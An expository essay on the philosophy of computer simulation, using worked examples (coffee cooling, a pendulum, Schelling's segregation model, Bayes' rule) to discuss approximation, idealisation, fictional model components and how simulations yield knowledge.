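# Computer Simulation as a Way of Knowing: Approximate Models, Prior Assumptions and the Judgement of Usefulness

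## How a computer simulation is made

A computer simulation is a run of a program that calculates, step by step, what a set of assumptions implies about some part of the world. The assumptions, usually equations or rules, are the model, and the part of the world that researchers want to learn about is the target system. Researchers use simulations when the target system is too big, too slow, too fast or too dangerous to experiment on, or when nobody can solve its equations by hand. For example, meteorologists simulate tomorrow's atmosphere, astronomers simulate the formation of galaxies, and epidemiologists simulate possible outbreaks.

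People calculated natural processes step by step long before they had computers. Cyrille Imbert, in a chapter of Magnani and Bertolotti's *Springer Handbook of Model-Based Science* (2017), recalls that Alexis Clairaut predicted the return of Halley's comet in 1758 by dividing the arithmetic among colleagues. Electronic computers made much larger calculations possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), scientists began using computer simulation just after the Second World War, in nuclear physics and meteorology. The physicists were designing the hydrogen bomb, and the meteorologists wanted to forecast the weather from the equations of moving air. In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann published the first such forecasts, computed on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Von Neumann argued for this kind of work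 in general on the grounds that physicists were doing many difficult experiments merely to find out facts that ought to follow from theories they already held.

### A cup of coffee

Suppose someone pours a cup of coffee at 90 °C and wants to know when it will cool to 60 °C. The modeller first chooses a target system and decides which of its features to track. The system could include the mug and the air above it, and the model could account for the coffee being cooler at the surface than in the middle. The simplest choice is to track only the coffee's average temperature and treat the room as a fixed background at 20 °C.

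The next choice is an assumption about how that number changes. According to Newton's law of cooling, a warm object loses heat at a rate proportional to the gap between its temperature and that of its surroundings. If $T$ is the temperature of the coffee, $R$ that of the room and $t$ the time in minutes, then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - R).$$

$k$ is a parameter that the modeller must set before the run. Here it is 0.05 per minute, a made-up but reasonable value. The equation has no separate term for evaporation, which matters for a hot open cup, and it treats the room temperature as constant. A modeller who knows this and still uses the equation is making an idealisation, a deliberate misdescription for the sake of simplicity.

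The equation describes change at every instant, whereas a digital computer works through a finite list of operations. So the modeller replaces continuous time by steps, which is an example of discretisation. The easiest recipe, Euler's method, treats the rate of cooling as constant during each step:

$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}} - h\,k\,(T_{\text{old}} - R),$$

where $h$ is the length of the step. Both the recipe and the step length are choices, and shorter steps buy accuracy with more arithmetic. With $h$ = 2 minutes the coffee loses a tenth of its remaining gap at every step.

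A program for this takes only a few lines, with a loop that applies the formula repeatedly. The programmer still has to choose a language, the number of digits to keep and a rule for stopping. The first three steps of the run are as follows.

| Minutes | Gap to the room at the start (°C) | Loss during the step (°C) | Temperature at the end (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 70.0 | 7.0 | 83.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 63.0 | 6.3 | 76.7 |
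| 4 to 6 | 56.7 | 5.67 | 71.03 |

If the loop continues, the temperature is 61.3 °C after ten minutes and 57.2 °C after twelve, so it crosses 60 °C between those times. Here the equation has an exact solution, $T = 20 + 70e^{-0.05t}$, so we can calculate the error that the steps introduce. The exact temperature at six minutes is 71.86 °C, about 0.8 degrees above the simulated value, and it reaches 60 °C at 11.2 minutes.

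The arithmetic alone does not justify the conclusion that the coffee will be ready in about eleven minutes. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, split the inference into two steps. The modeller first establishes something about a stand-in, here an imaginary liquid that obeys Newton's law of cooling exactly, and then applies it to the real cup. The last choice is therefore a judgement about how much the difference between the two matters. It hardly matters to someone who wants to avoid a burnt tongue. Settling the question requires comparing the model with real coffee (validation); checking that the program solves the equation (verification) is not enough.

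Professional simulations go through the same stages in more detail. Durán (2019), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, describes an example from the physicists M. M. Woolfson and G. J. Pert, in which a planet's gravity stretches and squeezes a moon moving along an oval orbit. Their model simplifies the moon to three equal masses joined by springs. The springs resist stretching and lose a little energy as they lengthen and shorten, as real rock does. To apply the equations to a particular case, Woolfson and Pert had to set ten values, including a planet mass of 2 × 10²⁷ kg, a starting time step of ten seconds and a total time of 125,000 seconds, just under a day and a half. In theory, the orbit should grow rounder because the moon loses energy while its angular momentum stays the same. The run shows how the orbit's shape changes over time.

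### What counts as a simulation

Narrowly defined, a computer simulation is just the run of a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. Broadly defined, a simulation also includes choosing the model, writing the program, displaying and interpreting the output, and justifying what one infers from it. The philosopher Eric Winsberg calls this whole activity a simulation study, which leaves the word "simulation" free for the run.

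Disputes about a simulation's results usually concern the study rather than the arithmetic, as in an example Durán describes. Zhongshi Zhang and colleagues simulated the climate of North Africa over the past 30 million years and concluded that the Sahara is 7 to 11 million years old, rather than the usual estimate of 2 to 3 million. They had no single equation for the age of a desert, so they ran a family of models with separate components for the atmosphere, the ocean, the land and the sea ice. One critic, Stefan Kröpelin, called the result "numerical speculation" with almost no geological evidence behind it. Zhang's team could answer that their atmosphere model reproduces today's African rainfall reasonably well.

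Philosophers have tried to define "simulation" more exactly, and the coffee example is a fair test of their definitions. Humphreys (1990), in *Computer simulations*, gave the working definition "any computer-implemented method for exploring the properties of mathematical models" where no analytic method, meaning no exact solution by formula, is available. By that standard the coffee run is not a simulation, since its equation has an exact solution. Hartmann (1996), in *The World as a Process*, objected that simulating can help even when a formula exists, for instance because a picture on a screen may convey more than complicated symbols on paper. He also objected that the definition does not mention change over time, and proposed that a simulation imitates one process by another. Imbert argues that the 1990 definition is also too broad, since economists readily use computers to analyse their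 models but avoid what they call simulation. The definition also does not mention a target system.

Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, put the target system in. On this later definition a concrete computing device must produce, through a process in time, solutions to a computational model, and the model must correctly represent the thing simulated. The thing may be a changing process or a fixed structure, which meets an objection that R. I. G. Hughes had raised against Hartmann's proposal. A computational model in this sense is more than an equation. Durán lists its six components, and the coffee has all of them:

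- a template that a computer can handle (the stepping formula);
- construction assumptions (one temperature throughout, a constant room);
- a correction set, the changes to try if the output fails to fit (add evaporation first);
- an interpretation ($T$ stands for degrees Celsius in this cup);
- an initial justification (Newton's law works well for many cooling objects);
- a representation of the output (the table).

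The problem with the 2004 definition is the phrase "correctly represent". If evaporation cooled the cup much faster than in the run, the definition would imply that nobody had simulated the coffee, when it seems more natural to say that somebody had simulated it badly. Ramón Alvarado's 2023 proposal, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that someone designed the representation, or put it forward as a hypothesis, to mimic the system. A simulation, like any other instrument, can then fail at its job and still be a simulation. Alvarado's wording is safer for models that their own makers know to be false in places. In *Layers of Models in Computer Simulations*, Boyer-Kassem (2014) worries instead that the concepts of the 2004 definition do not fully fit a more complex simulation from present-day physics.

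### Equations, agents and random numbers

The coffee run is an equation-based simulation, and so is a weather forecast. Forecasters treat the atmosphere as a continuous fluid and divide it into a grid of cells. They give each cell a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, then use the equations of fluid motion to update all the cells at each time step.

If the grid's cells are ten kilometres wide, the model cannot directly represent a cloud one kilometre across. But clouds block sunlight and release heat, so a forecast that ignores them will go wrong. Modellers therefore add a parametrisation, a simple formula that stands in for processes too small or too complex for the model to represent directly. Such a formula might give the fraction of a cell that cloud covers as a function of the cell's average humidity. Physics suggests the formula's general shape but seldom fixes the numbers in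 it, so modellers also rely on experience and trial and error, within the limits of their computing power. The coffee model has a less obvious parametrisation, the single number $k$, which stands in for the air currents over the cup and the flow of heat through its wall.

In an agent-based simulation, the modeller writes rules for individuals and lets them interact, with no equation governing the system as a whole. The standard example is the segregation model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two groups of agents stand at random on a board of 13 by 16 squares, some of them empty, and each agent checks the squares that touch its own. If agents are content only when at least a third of their neighbours belong to their own group, an agent with two such neighbours out of seven moves to an empty square where the condition holds. Each move changes the neighbourhood the agent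 leaves and the one it joins, so agents who were content may then want to move as well. Schelling found that the agents sort into separate blocks whether their preferences are strong or mild. He did the first runs by hand in 1969, and Durán notes that he urged his readers to use nickels and pennies instead of a computer.

Monte Carlo simulation, which developed alongside nuclear weapons calculations, uses random numbers to get its results. For example, it can estimate π by scattering points at random over a square that contains a circle touching all four sides. The circle covers π/4 of the square's area, so four times the share of points that land in the circle is close to π. If 785 out of 1,000 points fall inside, the estimate is 3.14. An estimate that close would be lucky, because the typical error with 1,000 points is about 0.05. Reducing that error tenfold takes a hundred times as many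 points.

It is disputed whether estimating π by scattering random points is simulation in the proper sense. The value of π is not random, and Hartmann reports the view that the method is just an efficient numerical technique for problems such as difficult integrals. One reply is that the computer does imitate a process, the imaginary scattering of points, even though that process is not what is being studied. The doubt disappears when the system being studied itself behaves randomly. For example, a program that follows neutrons through a block of uranium and draws a random number for each collision imitates the process being studied.

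### What simulations are for

Many simulations are used to make predictions. A prediction may be a single value, such as the position of a planet on a given date, a range of values, or a tendency of the whole system. Simulations can also estimate something about the past, such as the age of the Sahara.

Other simulations are made to help people understand a process. Schelling's board shows that strongly separated neighbourhoods can arise even among people who would accept a good deal of mixing, so separation alone does not prove strong prejudice. It does not forecast anything about an actual city. A close fit to data is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of insight. Hartmann warns that a modeller who keeps adding terms until the output matches the observations may match them without understanding the process.

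A third use is exploration, where the modeller does not yet have a definite question and varies the assumptions to see what happens. In the coffee program, one might add one part of milk at 5 °C to ten parts of coffee, keeping the same $k$. After six minutes the drink is at 65.4 °C if the milk goes in at the start and 65.0 °C if it goes in at the end. This suggests the hypothesis that adding milk early keeps the drink slightly warmer, which one could test with a thermometer. Hartmann's example from physics is the simulation of quarks and gluons, the constituents of protons and neutrons, at different temperatures. The runs showed abrupt changes of state, which theorists then tried to capture in simpler models.

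A simulation's aim affects how good it has to be. The philosopher Wendy Parker points out that detailed numerical forecasts may need stricter standards than conclusions about how a class of systems generally behaves.

### Bayes' rule

In the coffee example the value of $k$ was arbitrary. In practice a modeller has some idea of the value beforehand and refines it with measurements. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine that prior idea with the measurements.

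Suppose the mug came from a cupboard where one mug in four is plain and the rest are double-walled, and the two kinds look alike from the outside. The value of $k$ is 0.05 for a plain mug and 0.04 for a double-walled one. Before any measurement, the probability that this mug is plain is 0.25. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before taking the data into account. Two runs of the program give 71.0 °C after six minutes for a plain mug and 74.5 °C for a double-walled one. The thermometer reads 71 °C, but its readings scatter by about two degrees around the true value. The chance of reading 71 (to the nearest degree) is therefore about 0.20 if the mug is plain and 0.04 if it is double-walled. These probabilities, which the simulation helped to supply, are called likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the data if a hypothesis is true.

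Bayes' rule turns priors and likelihoods into a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

The denominator is the overall probability of the data, which one gets by multiplying prior and likelihood for every hypothesis and adding up the results. For the plain mug this gives

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.25}{0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.04 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.05}{0.08} = 0.625.$$

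One reading has raised the probability that the mug is plain from 25 to 62.5 per cent. If a second thermometer of the same kind, with errors independent of the first's, also reads 71, the same calculation with 62.5 per cent as the new prior gives 89 per cent. Someone who started out nearly certain that the mug was double-walled would need more readings to reach that probability.

The rule divides probability only among the hypotheses on the list. If the coffee had been in a paper cup, with a third value of $k$, the calculation would still have divided all the probability between the two kinds of mug.

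## Approximation, idealisation and fiction

Modellers know about most of the falsehoods in a simulation before they first run it. They leave processes out because nobody has a good equation for them, or because the equation would take too long to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual choice of equations as a compromise between what best describes the phenomenon and what a computer can handle. Discretisation then adds its own error. Modellers therefore expect some mismatch with observations, and finding one is not automatically a reason to drop the model. They need to know how large the error is, where it comes from and whether it changes the answer to their question.

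### Norton's distinction

People often use "approximation" and "idealisation" interchangeably, but Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, proposes to separate them. An approximation is a statement that describes the target system inexactly. An idealisation is a second system, real or imagined, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the target.

Norton's example is a body of unit mass falling through a thin medium such as air. If $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $c$ a friction coefficient, the speed after a time $t$ is

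$$v = \frac{g}{c}\left(1 - e^{-ct}\right) = gt - \frac{gct^2}{2} + \dots$$

Early in the fall the first term is much larger than the rest, so $v = gt$ is nearly right. With $c$ = 0.1 per second, it is 5 per cent too high after one second and 58 per cent too high after ten. As a statement about the body in air, $v = gt$ is an approximation. It is also the exact speed of a different body falling in a vacuum, and that body is an idealisation.

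The distinction matters, even though the numbers are the same either way, because one can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the description and dropping the second system, whereas the reverse can fail. For example, biologists often describe a growing colony of bacteria by an exponential curve. The curve is slightly wrong because the number of bacteria is always whole, and the relative error shrinks as the colony grows. But the curve does not become an exact description of an infinite colony, because the law would then reduce to infinity equals infinity.

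In other cases the second system exists but has the wrong properties. If one stretches a sphere of radius 1 in a single direction, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, for which the ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a result about 15 per cent too low, and lengthening the ellipsoid further would not remove the error. Norton finds the same problem in physics. An infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, in violation of energy conservation, although no finite chain can. Physicists who replace a very large system with an infinite one therefore have to check that the infinite system has the right properties.

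### The pendulum

A pendulum is a good test case because we can calculate the error exactly. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the string and the vertical, in radians, and $L$ the length of the string. Without friction,

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta.$$

This equation has no solution in terms of elementary functions. Textbooks therefore replace $\sin\theta$ by $\theta$, which is nearly the same for small angles, and get a simple formula for the period, the time of one full swing back and forth:

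$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}.$$

The small-angle formula for a pendulum gives a period of 2.006 seconds for a string one metre long, however wide the swing. It replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which makes the pull towards the middle too strong, by 2 per cent at 20 degrees and by 57 per cent at 90 degrees, so the formula's period is always too short.

| Release angle | True period (s) | Formula (s) | Formula too short by |
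|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.007 | 2.006 | 0.05% |
| 20° | 2.021 | 2.006 | 0.8% |
| 45° | 2.086 | 2.006 | 3.8% |
| 90° | 2.368 | 2.006 | 15% |

The formula is an approximation when it describes an ordinary pendulum. In the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens showed that if the string wraps against two suitably curved plates as it swings, the period is the same for every width of swing. Friction aside, the formula is exactly true of Huygens's pendulum, which is therefore an idealisation of the ordinary one.

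Whether an error of 0.8 per cent is small depends on what the formula is used for. A clockmaker who used it to choose the length of a pendulum that swings out to 20 degrees would build a clock that loses about eleven minutes a day. A student who timed the same swing to measure gravity would get 9.66 m/s² instead of 9.81. That may be fine for a school exercise, but the error is about three times the difference in gravity between the equator and the poles. However, the formula also predicts that making the string four times as long doubles the period, and this is exactly right even at 90 degrees, because the error is the same proportion of both periods and cancels out. If the question is whether wider swings take longer, the formula gives the wrong answer at every angle.

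Whether an error is tolerable depends on the context as well as its size. Norton declines to set a general limit, since an error of 10 per cent may be good in one context and terrible in another. It also depends on which property is being studied. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block to show how blocks stack, but not how they float.

### Five sources of error

The formula's error comes only from replacing the sine, whereas a simulation of a real pendulum can go wrong in at least five places.

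| Source of error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the model | The equation has no air resistance | Better equations |
| Parameters | The string is 1.01 m long and the modeller enters 1.00 m | Better measurement or calibration |
| Starting state | The pendulum starts at 21° and the modeller enters 20° | Better observation |
| Discretisation | The program moves time forward in steps | Shorter steps or a better stepping method |
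| Rounding | The computer keeps a limited number of digits | More digits |

More computing power helps most directly with discretisation. Suppose a program uses Euler's method, the recipe from the coffee example, to solve the small-angle equation for the one-metre pendulum released at 20 degrees. Each step adds a little energy that a real pendulum would not gain. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the swing widens to almost 33 degrees after ten seconds. With steps of a thousandth it reaches 21.0 degrees, and with steps of a ten-thousandth, 20.1. Each tenfold cut in step size requires ten times as much arithmetic. A better stepping method would achieve the same accuracy with far fewer steps.

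Shorter steps can make rounding worse. If the coffee program keeps only four digits and takes steps of a thousandth of a minute, the first step should cool the coffee by 0.0035 degrees, from 90.00 to 89.9965, but the program rounds the result back to 90.00. The same thing happens at every later step, so the simulated coffee never cools. Computers normally keep about sixteen digits, so such an obvious failure is rare, but small rounding errors can still accumulate over a long run. Keeping more digits takes more memory and time, so computing power helps here too if the modeller uses it for that purpose.

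Computing can also reduce structural error, but only where the modeller already knows what is missing. A computer can easily calculate $\sin\theta$, so anyone who simulates the pendulum can put the sine back and remove the 15 per cent error at 90 degrees. A finer grid lets a weather model represent some clouds directly that it previously had to parametrise. But if nobody has thought of including a law of air resistance, more computing will not add one.

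A faster computer also cannot improve a bad measurement of the string or the starting angle. It does let the modeller run an ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different values, to see how much the uncertainty affects the result. For the pendulum, entering 20 degrees instead of 21 changes the period by less than a tenth of a per cent. In the atmosphere, small differences in the starting state grow. If they double every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days.

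These errors are hard to tell apart in practice because an observer sees only their combined effect, and they can offset each other. In the coffee model, a value of $k$ that is slightly too high may compensate for the missing evaporation. Modellers sometimes build in such compensation deliberately, as Akio Arakawa did in his scheme for simulating the atmosphere. Statisticians use the term "model discrepancy" for the gap between model and reality that remains even at the best parameter values.

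### Fictions

Approximations and idealisations describe the target system inexactly. Some simulations also contain components that do not describe it even roughly, and there is a dispute about whether to call these fictions.

Some philosophers call every model a fiction. Physicists state that the ideal pendulum has a period proportional to the square root of its length, yet no ideal pendulum exists, so they appear to be talking about a fictional object. Hans Vaihinger's *Philosophy of "As If"* (1911) also defines fiction broadly, as anything that its users know contradicts reality. By that definition, the constant room temperature in the coffee model would be a fiction. Winsberg objected that rough maps also contradict reality, yet nobody considers them fiction.

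On Winsberg's alternative view, a representation is nonfiction if people offer it as a "good enough" guide to a particular part of the world. The fable of the grasshopper and the ant is fiction because it teaches a general lesson about preparing for winter and isn't offered as a guide to any actual grasshopper. A weather model is nonfiction by this test, even though it contains idealisations. Winsberg also argued that some simulations are nonfiction as a whole but have fictional parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of his examples.

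The first is artificial viscosity. A shock wave is an abrupt jump in pressure, such as the one in front of a supersonic aircraft. In air it can be less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which is too thin for the simulation's grid to resolve. Modellers therefore pretend that the fluid is extremely viscous at the shock, which spreads the jump over several grid cells. This makes the simulated shock far too thick, but the rest of the flow can still be accurate, because the conservation of mass, momentum and energy determines how the pressures on the two sides are related, whatever the thickness. A user can therefore rely on the simulated pressure behind the shock, but not on the shock's width.

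The second case is the simulation of a crack in silicon that Abraham, Broughton and colleagues (1998) described in *Spanning the continuum to quantum length scales in a dynamic simulation*. They treated the silicon far from the crack as a continuous elastic solid and followed about a million atoms nearer to it with classical mechanics. They used quantum mechanics only at the tip, where bonds break, for around 280 atoms. A silicon atom normally bonds with four neighbours, but at the edge of the quantum region the quantum calculation leaves some of them out. To complete the bonds, the team put invented atoms in their place. According to *An Overview of Multiscale Simulations of Materials*, these "silogens" behave mechanically like silicon but chemically like hydrogen, which forms only one bond. No such atom exists, and nobody claims that it describes the real atoms at the boundary. The method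 works for silicon's simple bonds but not for metals, which bond differently.

Philosophers cite silogens as a falsehood that makes the whole simulation work. Silogens solved the problem of the loose bonds, but the simulation was still inaccurate. In *Multiscale Simulations of Fracture in Silicon*, Bernstein (2004), one of the method's developers, reported that it ran stably for long periods, but that extending the crack took between 8 and 130 joules per square metre, whereas careful experiments gave about 2.5. The quantum region also seemed to make no difference to the results. In 1998 the team had compared two crack tips, only one of which had a quantum region, and had taken their similar speeds as a sign that the join between the regions was reliable. Bernstein later concluded that crack speed is not a sensitive test of how a material breaks. He blamed the simulation's errors on inaccurate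 forces, and a new method with better forces agreed well with experiment. The new method also treated the boundary differently, so the comparison does not show whether the silogens did any harm.

Toon (2010), in *Novel approaches to models*, objects that Winsberg's definition of fiction is too narrow. *I, Claudius* and *Schindler's Ark* are novels about real people and events, and readers may reasonably take them as good enough guides in certain respects, so Winsberg's test would make them nonfiction. Toon also points out that entire models may be fictions by the same test. On Margaret Morrison's reading, Maxwell's mechanical model of the ether was a deliberately imaginary account whose resemblance to its target was not obvious. Schelling's board, which is not a guide to any particular city, is arguably another case.

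Toon's novels are a problem for a general definition of fiction, but less of a problem for the distinction a modeller needs, between components that are supposed to resemble something in the target system and components that are not. Purves (2013), in *Finding truth in fictions*, criticises Winsberg for making that distinction depend on social norms about how people use a component. Purves has also proposed a test that avoids these norms, based on an idea of Ronald Laymon's. Making an idealisation more realistic usually makes the model more accurate, as when one adds air resistance to the pendulum, but making a fiction more realistic does not. A more realistic silogen would have four bonds, like real silicon, and the extra ones would dangle again.

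### "All models are wrong"

The best-known statement about false models comes from the British statistician George Box: "Essentially, all models are wrong, but some are useful". The mathematics magazine Plus traces this wording to a 1987 book by Box and Norman Draper. The first half had appeared in Box's article "Science and Statistics", published in 1976 in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, and the half about usefulness in his "Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building". SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) dates the "Robustness" paper to 1978, while Stata's *All models are wrong* (2005), a message on a statistics mailing list, gives a 1979 book as the source.

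Box drew two pieces of advice from the premise in 1976, and *All models are wrong, but some are useful* (2024) reproduces both passages. The first is that scientists should look for economical models, since no amount of elaboration will produce a correct one. This needs a further argument, because a more elaborate model may still be less wrong, as the pendulum model is with the sine put back. The usual argument is that each added parameter needs data to set it, and that a model with too many parameters can fit noise in the data. The second piece of advice is that scientists should worry about what is importantly wrong, and not about mice "when there are tigers abroad". This follows naturally from the premise, and what counts as important depends on the model's use. The missing sine matters a lot to a clockmaker but little to someone comparing two lengths of string.

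Box's claim in the later paper is more careful than the slogan. He wrote that it would be "very remarkable" if a simple model exactly represented any real system, which is a judgement about how likely simple models are to be exact.

Another objection is that "wrong" means little until someone states in which respect and by how much. A program that imitates a pocket calculator can reproduce every answer the calculator displays, but not its weight or battery life, so whether the program is wrong depends on what the word means. If "wrong" means inexact in at least one respect, then nearly every description is wrong, including "the coffee is at 71 °C", and the saying does not help anyone choose between models. If it means giving a wrong answer to the question at hand, the saying is false, since the small-angle formula is right about the longer string. It is better to make a specific, true claim,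 such as that the formula's period is 0.8 per cent too short at 20 degrees. "Useful" also needs qualifying, because a model is useful for some purpose, and philosophers discuss this under the name of adequacy for purpose.

The saying therefore cannot defend a particular model against criticism, because the fact that some models are useful does not show that this one is. Zhang's team could not have answered the critic of their Sahara simulations by pointing out that all models are wrong, since that is equally true of a model that gives the desert its usual, younger age. They instead pointed to the match with today's African rainfall, which is at least a specific respect in which their model is accurate. A critic can then ask how close the match is, and whether the model is also accurate for a climate millions of years ago.

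## In what sense a model comes before the evidence

Modellers usually write down their assumptions before they have the measurements that will show how far off those assumptions are. People therefore sometimes call a model, or its results, "a priori", Latin for "from what comes before". The phrase has several meanings, and a simulation can be a priori in one sense but not in others.

### Three meanings of "a priori"

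In the coffee example, the modeller chose Newton's law of cooling and a value for $k$ before putting a thermometer in the cup. The model was a priori in the sense that the modeller fixed it before seeing the data that would test it. The program then calculated that the coffee would be at 71.03 °C after six minutes. This result was a priori in a second sense, because it followed from the assumptions without any new observation. The 25 per cent probability that the mug was plain was a priori in a third sense, as the prior in Bayes' rule.

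A program can derive its result without any new observation even if the modeller did not fix the model before seeing the evidence. Suppose the modeller reads 71 °C after six minutes and only then looks for a value of $k$ that makes the program output 71. The match does not test the model, because the modeller chose $k$ to produce it. If the thermometer had read 74.5 °C, a $k$ of 0.04 would have matched just as well. A reading at twelve minutes would be a test, since the modeller did not use it to choose $k$.

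A prior probability comes before a particular body of data, but it can still draw on earlier experience. The 25 per cent came from knowing which mugs were in the cupboard. A prior is also the probability of some hypothesis, and when everyone knows the model is false, it is not obvious what that hypothesis is.

Philosophers normally use "a priori" more strictly, for knowledge whose justification does not depend on experience, such as the knowledge that 7 is a prime number. Simulation models seldom meet that standard. Tomorrow's weather forecast comes before tomorrow's measurements, but meteorologists start it from recent observations, and its equations contain measured constants such as the strength of gravity. They also chose some of the numbers in its cloud formulas to correct errors in earlier forecasts. Schelling's board comes closer because he stipulated its rules, but only as long as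 nobody applies it to a real city.

Asking which evidence a model came before is more informative than asking whether it is a priori. For example, the match between Zhang's atmosphere model and today's African rainfall is a test only to the extent that the model was not adjusted using the rainfall records.

### "If the model holds" and "this is true"

The coffee simulation bears on two claims. The first is that if the coffee starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, and the temperature gap shrinks by a tenth every two minutes, the coffee will be at 71.03 °C after six minutes. The second is that the coffee in this cup will be at about 71 °C after six minutes.

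Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, proposes the conditional as the standard way to state a simulation's result. Scientists who state a result this way are committed only to the claim that the output follows from the assumptions. They often leave out assumptions that everybody accepts, and if they accept all of them, they may simply announce that simulations have shown that a planet will capture a certain asteroid. This abbreviation is harmless among people who agree about the assumptions, but where they disagree, as in the Sahara case, it hides the assumptions in dispute.

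The two claims need different evidence. To support the conditional, one can inspect the code, redo some of the arithmetic by hand or compare the output with an exact solution, but measuring the coffee's temperature doesn't help. The claim about the actual cup needs the same support, plus evidence that the assumptions hold closely enough for this coffee. If a thermometer reads 60 °C after six minutes, the claim about the cup is false and the conditional is still true. It follows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one, and a large simulation may have hundreds of assumptions.

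The conditional is also easy to misstate. Newton's law itself implies 71.86 °C after six minutes, not the 71.03 that the stepped version gives. A true conditional about Newton's law therefore needs a margin of error. In this case one can calculate the margin without touching the coffee. The error that a single step introduces is at most

$$\frac{h^2k^2}{2}(T-R) = \frac{2^2 \times 0.05^2}{2} \times 70 = 0.35 \text{ degrees},$$

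and with this equation earlier errors shrink as the run goes on. After three steps the total is at most 1.05 degrees, and the actual error is 0.83. For most scientific simulations nobody can derive such a bound, and modellers have to estimate it.

### Simulations as arguments

According to Beisbart, scientists can learn about a planet or a storm from a program that never observes it because a simulation is an argument. The scientist supplies what is already known as premises, the computer derives a conclusion, and the conclusion is justified to the extent that the premises are true and support it.

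Beisbart took the idea from Norton, who had defended the same view of thought experiments in science. Galileo, for example, considered the belief that heavier bodies fall faster. If one ties a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair is heavier than either stone and so should fall faster than both. Reasoning alone therefore shows that the belief contradicts itself. Norton claimed that any thought experiment can be reconstructed as an argument that justifies its conclusion equally well, and that a person who performs the thought experiment actually goes through that argument. Beisbart calls the corresponding claims about simulation the reconstruction thesis and the practice thesis.

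For the coffee, the reconstruction is short:

1. At the start the coffee is at 90 °C and the room is at 20 °C.
2. In every two minutes the coffee loses a tenth of the gap between its temperature and the room's, and the room's temperature does not change.
3. Therefore the coffee is at 71.03 °C after six minutes.

Beisbart's example is a piece of gum hanging from the ceiling by a thread. Friction slows the gum down while somebody keeps pushing it. For some settings no formula gives its motion, and for some the model is chaotic, so one has to calculate the motion step by step. As with the coffee, some premises of the reconstruction give the starting values, here the angle and speed, others state how each value follows from the previous ones, and the conclusion lists the later values. In general, the premises are the starting values and the claim that the target system changes as if somebody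 were applying the program's algorithm to it. Beisbart restricts the thesis to simulations without random numbers, although he expects it to hold for Monte Carlo methods too.

One objection is that computers round their numbers and so do not follow their algorithms exactly. If the premises imply one number and the computer prints another, the printed number contradicts the premises, and the simulation is not an argument. Beisbart considers replacing ordinary addition in the premises with the machine's version of it. But scientists rarely know how their machine rounds at each step, and they would not believe that a piece of gum moves according to those rules. He instead weakens the conclusion to the claim that the angles take approximately the printed values. He accepts that several slightly different arguments fit the same run and that the choice among them depends on the purpose of the reconstruction.

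False premises are a bigger problem. Cosmologists simulate how matter gathered into galaxies by following artificial particles that they all agree do not exist. An argument about nonexistent particles does not seem to have a true conclusion about the universe. Beisbart offers two solutions. The argument may be about an imaginary system of particles, in which case a further inference is needed to reach a conclusion about the universe. Or one can rewrite the premises as the claim that matter is distributed *as if* it consisted of such particles, which may be true.

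Both repairs are legitimate, but they move the difficulty into the further inference or into the words "as if". For example, a derivation that uses artificial viscosity does not show that the pressure behind the shock is reliable and the shock's width is not. Beisbart admits that his reconstructions do not explain how scientists come to trust the premises, but replies that one could usually present their reasons for that trust as arguments too. The reconstruction thesis is therefore convincing as an account of the conditional claim, but for the claim about the world it only identifies the premises that need support.

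### New knowledge from old

Beisbart argues that people can learn something by deriving a conclusion their premises already contain, because they do not automatically know everything that follows from what they know. Someone may know the law of cooling and both temperatures and still not know when the coffee will be cool enough to drink. The conclusion is new in the sense that the person did not believe it before, and Beisbart asks anyone who wants a stronger sense of "new" to spell it out.

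In *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, Parker (2020) defines knowledge as genuinely new for a person only if what the person already knew did not warrant it. Whatever follows mathematically from known facts counts as already warranted. For example, a man who knows that he is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 75.5 kilograms, and who knows how to calculate body mass index, learns nothing genuinely new by calculating that his is 23.3.

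Parker argues that people can get new knowledge from simulations even by this demanding standard. Her example is Jane, who knows that a forecasting system is very reliable and reads its forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be about 22 °C. Nothing Jane knew before warranted that belief. Parker compares the forecast to a pathologist's statement that a tumour is benign. The patient has not seen the tissue and could not interpret it, but now has good evidence that the pathologist's evidence supports that conclusion. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. In Jane's case, the underlying evidence is the weather observations used to set the forecast's starting state and whatever supports its equations. Scientists who run simulations can also be in Jane's position if they lack some of those observations or the background to interpret them.

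Parker presents this as a challenge to Beisbart, but they disagree only slightly. She agrees that a simulation model contains no information about the world beyond what is implicit in its assumptions. The knowledge is new to Jane because other people had the evidence and she did not. Evidence from simulation is therefore easy to count twice. A meteorologist who has already studied this morning's pressure readings should not treat a forecast computed from the same readings as an independent observation.

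Parker's definition also implies that mathematicians who know their axioms never gain genuinely new knowledge by proving a theorem, because the theorem follows mathematically from what they already know. This awkward consequence is a reason to keep Beisbart's weaker sense of "new" as well.

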